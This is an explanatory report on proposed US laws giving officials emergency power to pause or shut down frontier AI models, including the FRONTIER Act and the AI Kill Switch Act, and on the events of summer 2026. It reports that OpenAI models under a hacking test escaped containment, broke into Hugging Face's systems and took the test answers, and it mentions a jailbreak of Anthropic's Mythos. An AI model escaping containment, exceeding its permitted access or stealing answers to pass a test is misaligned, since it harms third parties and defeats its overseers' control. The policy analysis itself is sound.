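# Legislative proposals for explicit AI emergency authority

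## What an AI emergency power is, and which proposals exist

An AI emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government official order a company to immediately pause, restrict or shut down an artificial intelligence system that has become dangerous. The United States has no such statute. Since 2024, an advocacy group in Washington and House members of both parties have drafted several, but Congress had enacted none as of early December 2026. The drafts differ on which official gives the order, what has to go wrong before it can be given, and whether it can apply to a model still in training.

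### Models, weights and the frontier

An AI model of the kind these drafts cover is stored as a very large file of numbers. To train it, the developer starts with more or less random values, runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through them on thousands of specialised chips, and repeatedly adjusts each value slightly until the outputs improve. The final numbers are called the model weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input turns into an output. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it.

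An order against inference cuts off users but leaves the weights on the developer's disks, ready to run again. An order against training halts a model that no customer has yet touched. Between the two lies internal use, since a developer may run a finished model for its own staff long before selling it. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Its emergency section therefore lists development, deployment and internal use separately, as the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out. (Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's sponsors.)

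A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Capability is hard to measure in a statute, so drafters use the size of the training effort instead, though this doesn't measure danger. The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The other House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a model above the dollar threshold one year could fall below it the next, even though its operation count hasn't changed.

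### From bill to law

A federal bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. It receives a number (H.R. for the House, S. for the Senate) and goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber for a vote, but most bills never leave committee. The other chamber has to pass the same text, and the president then signs or vetoes it. Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills expire when it ends. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027.

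PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) places the FRONTIER Act at the second of five stages (introduced, committee, floor, president, law). According to another tracker, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced.

Some proposals circulate without having been introduced in a legislature. A lawmaker may announce a bill weeks before introducing it, and an outside group may publish a model law, which is a complete draft statute that it hopes a lawmaker will adopt in whole or in part.

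### What counts as emergency authority

Emergency authority is a legal power to issue binding orders about a defined danger immediately, before the usual rulemaking or hearing has taken place. Those procedures are deliberately slow. To make a rule, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and only then issues a binding final rule; the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days for each of its main sets of rules. Penalising a particular company normally requires notice and a hearing. Under an emergency order, a company must comply even while it contests the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, lets a company ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but the order stays in force until the Secretary answers.

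An AI emergency power lets an official act at once, but only against a defined danger. The statute names a trigger, an event or finding without which the official may not act. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened, while the FRONTIER Act requires a present or impending risk of catastrophe. Public debate often confuses this kind of power with four other things, which have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

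Licensing, the most familiar of them, requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The developer has to show that the model is acceptable, and if the agency does nothing, the developer cannot proceed. Under an emergency power, the developer may go ahead until an official makes a finding against it. Rep. Trahan's office explains that under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce has to justify an emergency order if the company demands a hearing. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI and bar developers from deploying systems without complying with it, so it belongs with the licensing schemes. Some of the drafts include both licensing and an emergency power.

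A standing ban, or a moratorium if it is temporary, takes effect on the day the law does, without an official first having to make a finding. Congress has made the judgement in advance for every company the ban covers, including those whose systems have never caused a problem.

The name "kill switch" can also obscure the difference between having a means of shutdown and having the authority to order its use. The AI Kill Switch Act covers both, in separate subsections. Under subsection (b), the Secretary of Homeland Security must require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. A company could maintain these means without ever receiving an order to use them. Subsection (c), headed "Emergency authority", lets the Secretary order a company to use them or take other proportionate action. The sponsors'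 press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), makes the same distinction but describes a looser trigger for orders. It refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", whereas the bill requires the Secretary to determine that a listed incident has occurred. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act describes a power to give orders but no separate duty on developers to be able to carry them out.

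Finally, a government without an AI emergency statute can use an older law. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply, to require developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can act quickly under an older law because the power already exists, but they have to apply wording that Congress chose for another purpose. The law will also usually lack limits designed for AI, such as a date on which an order against a model expires. Under the FRONTIER Act, the emergency section would be the "exclusive means", according to the summary, by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore prevent officials from using older laws to restrict these models, at least when catastrophe is the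 stated reason.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The clearest contrast with an emergency power is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban one class of AI system and pause work on another until a new federal department has written rules.

Reports conflict on whether the bill has been formally introduced. On September 3, 2026, Sen. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day. The sponsors unveiled it again on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, wrote that they had now introduced it and linked to the full text on Sanders's website. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban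 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as "as-yet unnumbered", and no bill number appears to have surfaced since.

The bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of "superintelligence," one based on general ability and the other on the capacity to disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, defines the first to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the later text mention only exceeding human performance. Researchers usually call a system that equals human reasoning artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond it, so the word "match" would extend the ban to both. A literal reader could argue that the best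 models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. In the September 3 version, the disempowerment definition expressly includes overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

The pause covers a wider group of systems, those whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more, according to Stan's account of the bill's official summary. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The pause would begin immediately and end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so a slow confirmation fight or a small budget would prolong it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

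After the pause, a licensing regime would require companies to get a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and, according to Roll Call, win final approval before public release. The department would watch for "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Accounts differ on what would happen to a system that shows them. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' September 3 summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

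Individuals who break or try to evade the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the two call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls to prevent its development in other countries.

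The sponsors' case rests partly on a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and partly on the developers' own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, but Sen. Sanders's office argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two industry employees who support the remedy, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems and a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

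Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and worries about the same danger, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged hearing another objection, from the tech industry and others, that a mandatory American pause makes little sense without an international agreement.

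The choice between a ban and an emergency power depends on timing. If the feared system can defeat attempts to control it, a power that is used only after an incident may come too late for an order to work. A ban avoids this problem, but it also stops harmless work and still requires official judgement, since somebody must decide whether a system exceeds human ability "across domains" before anyone can be imprisoned for building it.

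### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of restriction on March 25, 2026, when he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which the U.S. Senate referred to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. His office presented it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

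From the day of enactment, the bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center. The definition covers any site that developers use to build or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid-cooled hardware or equipment that can feed at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Data centers already in operation could carry on as they are, as could every model inside them, so the moratorium would do nothing about a model that is already misbehaving.

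S. 4214 also gives no official the power to lift the moratorium. It stays in place until Congress passes one or more further laws covering federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a sharing of the industry's wealth. For new data centers, the laws must also cover union jobs, a local right of refusal, and bans on subsidies and on increases in household electricity bills. One of the laws must expressly state that the moratorium is over, so the moratorium would continue if Congress met every other condition but omitted that statement.

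The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. At the outset, the United States would not have passed such laws itself. Domestic enforcement is weaker. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for building in violation of it.

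### The proposals with an emergency power

Four drafts would give federal officials an emergency power over AI. The two older ones come from the Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research and advocacy organisation in Washington that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), published in March, presented the Center's first model law, which combined permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The Center said the model law corresponded to the fourth "line of effort" in a 284-page Action Plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had studied AI risks for the State Department, though it did not agree with every suggestion in the plan.

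On April 30, the Center for AI Policy published a successor, *Model Legislation* (2025), which kept the same main elements but based permits on audits by independent private firms. By then the organisation was running out of money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public appeal that its traditional donors had not come through and that it would have to close unless it received new funding within 30 days. It closed later in 2025, leaving the texts without an institution to promote them.

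The two House bills arrived together on July 23, 2026, and both have sponsors from each party.

| Proposal | Author | Date | Who would hold the power | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA) | Center for AI Policy | March 2024 | A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Model law, not enacted |
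| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act (RAIA) | Center for AI Policy | April 2025 | A dedicated federal AI office | Model law, not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) | July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four others | July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | In committee |

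The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated July 13, ten days before he introduced the bill. The copy of the FRONTIER Act on Trahan's website is stamped July 22, the day before that bill was introduced.

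## The events of summer 2026 and the case for a written power

In the six weeks before the two House bills appeared, the Commerce Department used an export law to force two AI models off the market, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. Supporters of an explicit emergency power cite the first event as an example of what officials do when they have no suitable statute, and the second as an example of the danger the power is meant to address.

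### The June 12 order

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 by signing Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for government assessment of frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists, companies may submit unreleased models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some critics of the draft feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, so the signed order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting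 requirement" for new models. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order had the basic structure of a workable regime but criticised it for leaving participation optional.

Ten days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick gave no reason, set the restriction to run "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI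 models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models. Commerce had no agreed test to decide between these accounts, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for that reason. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed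 the order and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce eased its restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details. He dropped the licence requirement on June 30, after 18 days, and the models returned on July 1.

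### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported in mid-July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment without direct internet access, and had deliberately weakened their tendency to refuse such work. The models reached the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", though it found no sign that the models had any aim beyond solving the test.

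Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion with help from its own AI agents. OpenAI's staff had separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It did not mention any government order in its account of the events.

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) linked the bill directly to the incident. It is debatable whether an event that began in a test would meet the bill's trigger. An August opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), stressed that the models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

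Neither of the government's June measures suited this kind of event. Officials might never have learned of the prototype through a framework for examining models shortly before release, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A licence rule for foreign customers would not have mattered either, because the prototype had no customers.

### Rozenshtein's argument

Three days after the June order, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He found the order's legal basis plausible. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment, and it had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But he saw a difficulty in identifying exactly what Anthropic would be exporting.

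The model weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the flaw. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon, but a ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to catch such answers, which was the point in dispute. Access to the running model is a form of remote use, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January, the House had passed a bill that would extend the controls to such use, the Remote Access Security Act.

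Rozenshtein concluded that the problem would outlast the dispute with Anthropic. The government had shown that it could shut off a frontier model worldwide, and had done so with a letter he called "standardless". He argued that if Washington intends to treat these models as national-security assets, Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar request only days earlier, asking for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism. Anthropic kept to that position after the order, asking for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

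The legal case looked weaker once Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Lutnick had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but had applied it to foreigners from every country. He hadn't said what military-intelligence use the models served. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis, but its analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described a worldwide requirement on these grounds as "without precedent".

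The export rules require a "release" of technology, and the Harvard essay also questioned whether letting a foreigner in the United States use a model counts as one. The user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce could respond that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a practice called distillation. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay found sanctions law an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". Legion Legaltech, a company challenging the order, made the "informational materials" argument in a federal lawsuit on June 23.

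### Licensing without a licensing law

On June 26 OpenAI, like Anthropic, changed its release plans, limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone. The executive branch was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it, without a statute authorizing it to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

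The evidence that OpenAI was compelled is circumstantial. Conner infers it from the timing, since OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Commerce shut down a competitor's models. No explicit threat to OpenAI has come to light, and a company might have its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But Conner's argument doesn't depend on an explicit threat, because any developer that receives a "voluntary" request now knows what may happen if it refuses.

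The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, listed questions outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A published statute would at least specify which models are covered.

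### The argument for a statute, and the objections

The case for a written power is that an AI emergency is possible, and the government will act in one whether or not Congress has prepared for it. Officials will then be relying on an older law without a suitable trigger, limits or review, so Congress should settle these in advance. Conner's version would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

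The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that an emergency is possible, because models got past their containment and did real damage to a company that had no part in the test. It is weaker evidence that the government would have to step in. OpenAI had turned off safeguards used in its public products, and the companies involved ended the intrusion themselves. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, with its own AI agents defending its systems, and a hospital or a water utility might not have been. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A shutdown order can work against that aim. Axios reported that American allies lost tools they had been using for cyber defence when Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became unavailable in June.

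*RTFB* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Center for AI Policy's first model law, responded to critics of the law's emergency powers. Mowshowitz asked what they wanted a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to human survival, and whether the president should ask Congress to pass a law. He wrote that either the president can tell a frontier project to stop or the president can't, and he considered the latter "rather insane as an option". He believed the power already existed in practice, with elections as the check on it. One reader wondered in reply whether the government would fire missiles at Google's data centres and argue about the legality afterwards.

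Legal ambiguity can be useful because it makes officials hesitate, but a vague law can also give them an argument for acting. On June 8 Just Security, an online law and policy journal, predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit scheme for AI that lacked "plausible statutory backing". Commerce issued its order four days later. It did have a plausible statute, so the prediction wasn't exactly wrong. Legion Legaltech did not sue until the models had been off for eleven days, and Commerce withdrew the order itself a week after that. The weak legal footing may have encouraged Lutnick to settle quickly, though his letters credit Anthropic's cooperation. The doubt didn't help Anthropic, which had to choose within hours between obeying a questionable order and risking prosecution.

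The June order is also the best evidence that existing powers suffice. It removed two models from worldwide use in a single evening, and a new statute would be unlikely to work much faster. The James Madison Institute, a think tank opposed to a new regulatory checkpoint, adds that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release by agreement with the developers. The institute says developers could give the center a few weeks' access to any model with materially new abilities. This would need no new law, but it would depend on the developer's consent, and according to Sacks, Commerce turned to export controls because Anthropic had said no.

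Export law also targets foreign users, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Lutnick's order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving all its American customers. Export law is even less useful when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own laboratory, as OpenAI's did. Officials might find another old statute that covers more, but they would have to make a new legal argument during the crisis.

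The objection that a written power invites use is harder to answer. Mowshowitz shared the worry that a government with emergency powers will invent emergencies, though he disliked it even more when officials did the same thing under another name. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". An explicit statute does make it easier to act, because an official who might have hesitated over a strained reading of export law would have no such reason to hesitate. (Some opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act have a separate complaint. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory shutdown switches would themselves endanger critical infrastructure. That is an objection to the bill's technical mandate rather than to the authority to give orders.)

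Supporters can reply that Congress would write the limits into the same statute as the power, but those limits would do little if officials could still use export law instead. Officials in a hurry, or in a quarrel with a particular company, would have strong reason to pick the law with fewer conditions. The FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause is meant to remove that choice, at least for catastrophic risk. Conner goes further and wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whatever law the government uses.

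## Who may give an order, and to whom

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June, no other agency reviewed the decision. The FRONTIER Act would keep that department in charge. The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and would have to consult only a subordinate, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law, RAAIA, would divide it between a new agency and the president.

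### The choice of office

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security acts "through the Director" of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their computer networks. Its expertise is better suited to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in than to one in which a model has helped someone make a pathogen. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither can veto an order, and the bill sets no deadline for their replies, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could finish the consultation in an hour or let it drag on.

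Homeland Security might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. Until then, the department would often depend on news reports, victims or its own investigators. It could subpoena documents and testimony once it knew where to look.

Commerce would probably be faster and better informed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Under Secretary would already receive incident reports from developers and would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. An organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its model-testing arm. A June discussion draft included the center in its opening subtitle, according to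 the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section doesn't mention the center, though the Secretary could still ask for its help.

The drawback of this speed is that nobody outside the department has to hear the case before the Secretary acts. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. A bipartisan 2024 bill sponsored by Senator Mitt Romney also put an AI safety office in Commerce, but FedScoop reported that its under secretary would need Senate confirmation. The Senate does confirm the secretaries of both departments, and the president can dismiss either one. Under the FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause, a president who wanted an emergency order would have to get it from the Commerce Secretary.

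RAAIA was meant to put specialists in charge. The Senate would confirm the head of its proposed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, according to Mowshowitz. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving between the agency and the industry, but thought the rule might be too harsh because it would exclude many of the people who know most about training these models. The agency could, however, hire quickly and pay 150 percent of base salary for many posts.

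Under the model law, the agency's administrator could act before the president did. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson, a critic of the law, objected that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, though the administrator could still act alone until then. A presidential declaration would allow stronger measures, including any that "the Administrator deems necessary" within the statute's scheme. Chilson also objected that the agency would fund itself from fines and fees, weakening Congress's control over its budget.

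Mowshowitz asked an experienced political operative to read the RAAIA draft. The operative thought it was professionally written but called creating a new agency a serious mistake, because an existing one could handle the logistics and enforcement sooner. Mowshowitz considered the question open, since a new agency might develop its own culture and attract better staff. For an emergency power, the start-up time is a strong argument against a new agency. Neither House bill requires new regulations before an order can be issued, so either secretary could use the power soon after enactment. RAAIA's agency would first have to be set up, and it would have a year just to define its most dangerous class of system.

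*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a standing regulator and a "residual emergency authority". The regulator would set safety standards, and the government would use the emergency authority only when an imminent threat outpaced those standards. Officials would already have been dealing with the companies for years when an emergency arose.

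### Which companies are covered

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules for frontier AI and finds that they broadly agree on how to govern but differ on what to govern. The emergency proposals also differ on what to govern.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order to any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The entity's revenue doesn't matter, so a start-up that has never sold anything could receive an order. The bill defines "large" and "very large" developers by revenue and spending, but those categories determine who must publish safety plans and hire assessors.

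The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate a covered AI system or a system that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Act exempts entities that operate or supply the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

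Congressman Ted Lieu's press release describes the bill as imposing a duty on developers, but its text covers operators. A cloud provider that earns enough from reselling another company's model could therefore receive an order, which would help if the developer refused to act. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, read the bill as aimed at frontier developers and "initial systems builders". She expected few companies to reach the revenue threshold and didn't think the bill would apply to businesses that only use a product with ChatGPT inside.

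RAAIA sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system starts as low-concern, with no restrictions, if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ operations. Above that threshold it is medium-concern, and the developer must test it every month. If it scores 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, it becomes high-concern and needs permits, so the developer must stop training and report to the agency. A system is also high-concern if it has a capability that could pose major security risks, or if it is at or near the frontier. The tiers determine who needs a permit, but they don't limit emergency action to one named company, since the president could impose a general moratorium.

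Chilson wrote that RAAIA would govern even weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that the draft explicitly exempts it. According to Mowshowitz, forecasting systems are on a list of uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a much lighter burden than a full application but still requires some paperwork.

### Converting dollars into operations

The House bills' thresholds can be compared by calculating how long a chip takes to do the work. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.

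The same assumptions put all four proposals on one scale:

| Threshold | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA, medium concern | 10²⁴ | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 50 million | $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |
| RAIA exemption | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 500 million | $1 billion |

(The Center for AI Policy (2025) described RAIA, its second model law, as exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, which may cover more than one model.)

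On these figures, the AI Kill Switch Act has the slightly lower technical threshold of the two House bills. The other bill's threshold is lower if an hour on the chip costs less than $1.44, because 10²⁶ operations would then cost under $100 million. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Nvidia's B200, at the same 40 percent utilization, performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes 31 million chip-hours. It would cost $123 million at $4 an hour and $93 million at $3. Training at 8-bit precision can roughly double the speed and halve the cost.

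The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the "prevailing market price". Cloud companies charge much more for short rentals than for long contracts, so the Secretary's choice of price could decide whether a model is covered. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly avoids this problem by covering a model that passes either of two tests, 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in computing costs.

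The proposals also differ in which computing work counts toward their thresholds. RAAIA's initial threshold counts only the final training run. The FRONTIER Act adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good results. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to the computing power used to "develop" a system, which could arguably include failed runs and experiments. Developers can spend a great deal on those, so a model well below 10²⁶ operations might still exceed the $100 million threshold.

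### Who can move the thresholds

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must weigh the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, how developers release the weights, and the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities in national security. The update could widen or narrow coverage but couldn't remove the non-commercial exemption.

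It is less clear whether the Secretary could drop the revenue condition. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an agency's power to "modify" a statutory requirement allowed only moderate changes. A company could argue that a power to "update" is no broader.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the thresholds can only go up. The Under Secretary must set them at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. But the bill authorises only increases. If a better training method produced a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law before the Secretary could issue an order against it. (The clause also refers to lettered subsections of a definitions section that uses numbers, a slip left over from drafting.)

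RAAIA's administrator would review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. Chilson objected to a "one-way ratchet" that would make rules hard to loosen. Mowshowitz, who was more sympathetic, also thought the annual review should cover whether each threshold was still necessary.

### Four test cases

The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which include some of the most worrying ones. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that is still being trained. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a first-time developer halfway to that threshold could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model yet. But the bill also refers to a developer that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which supports the opposite reading.

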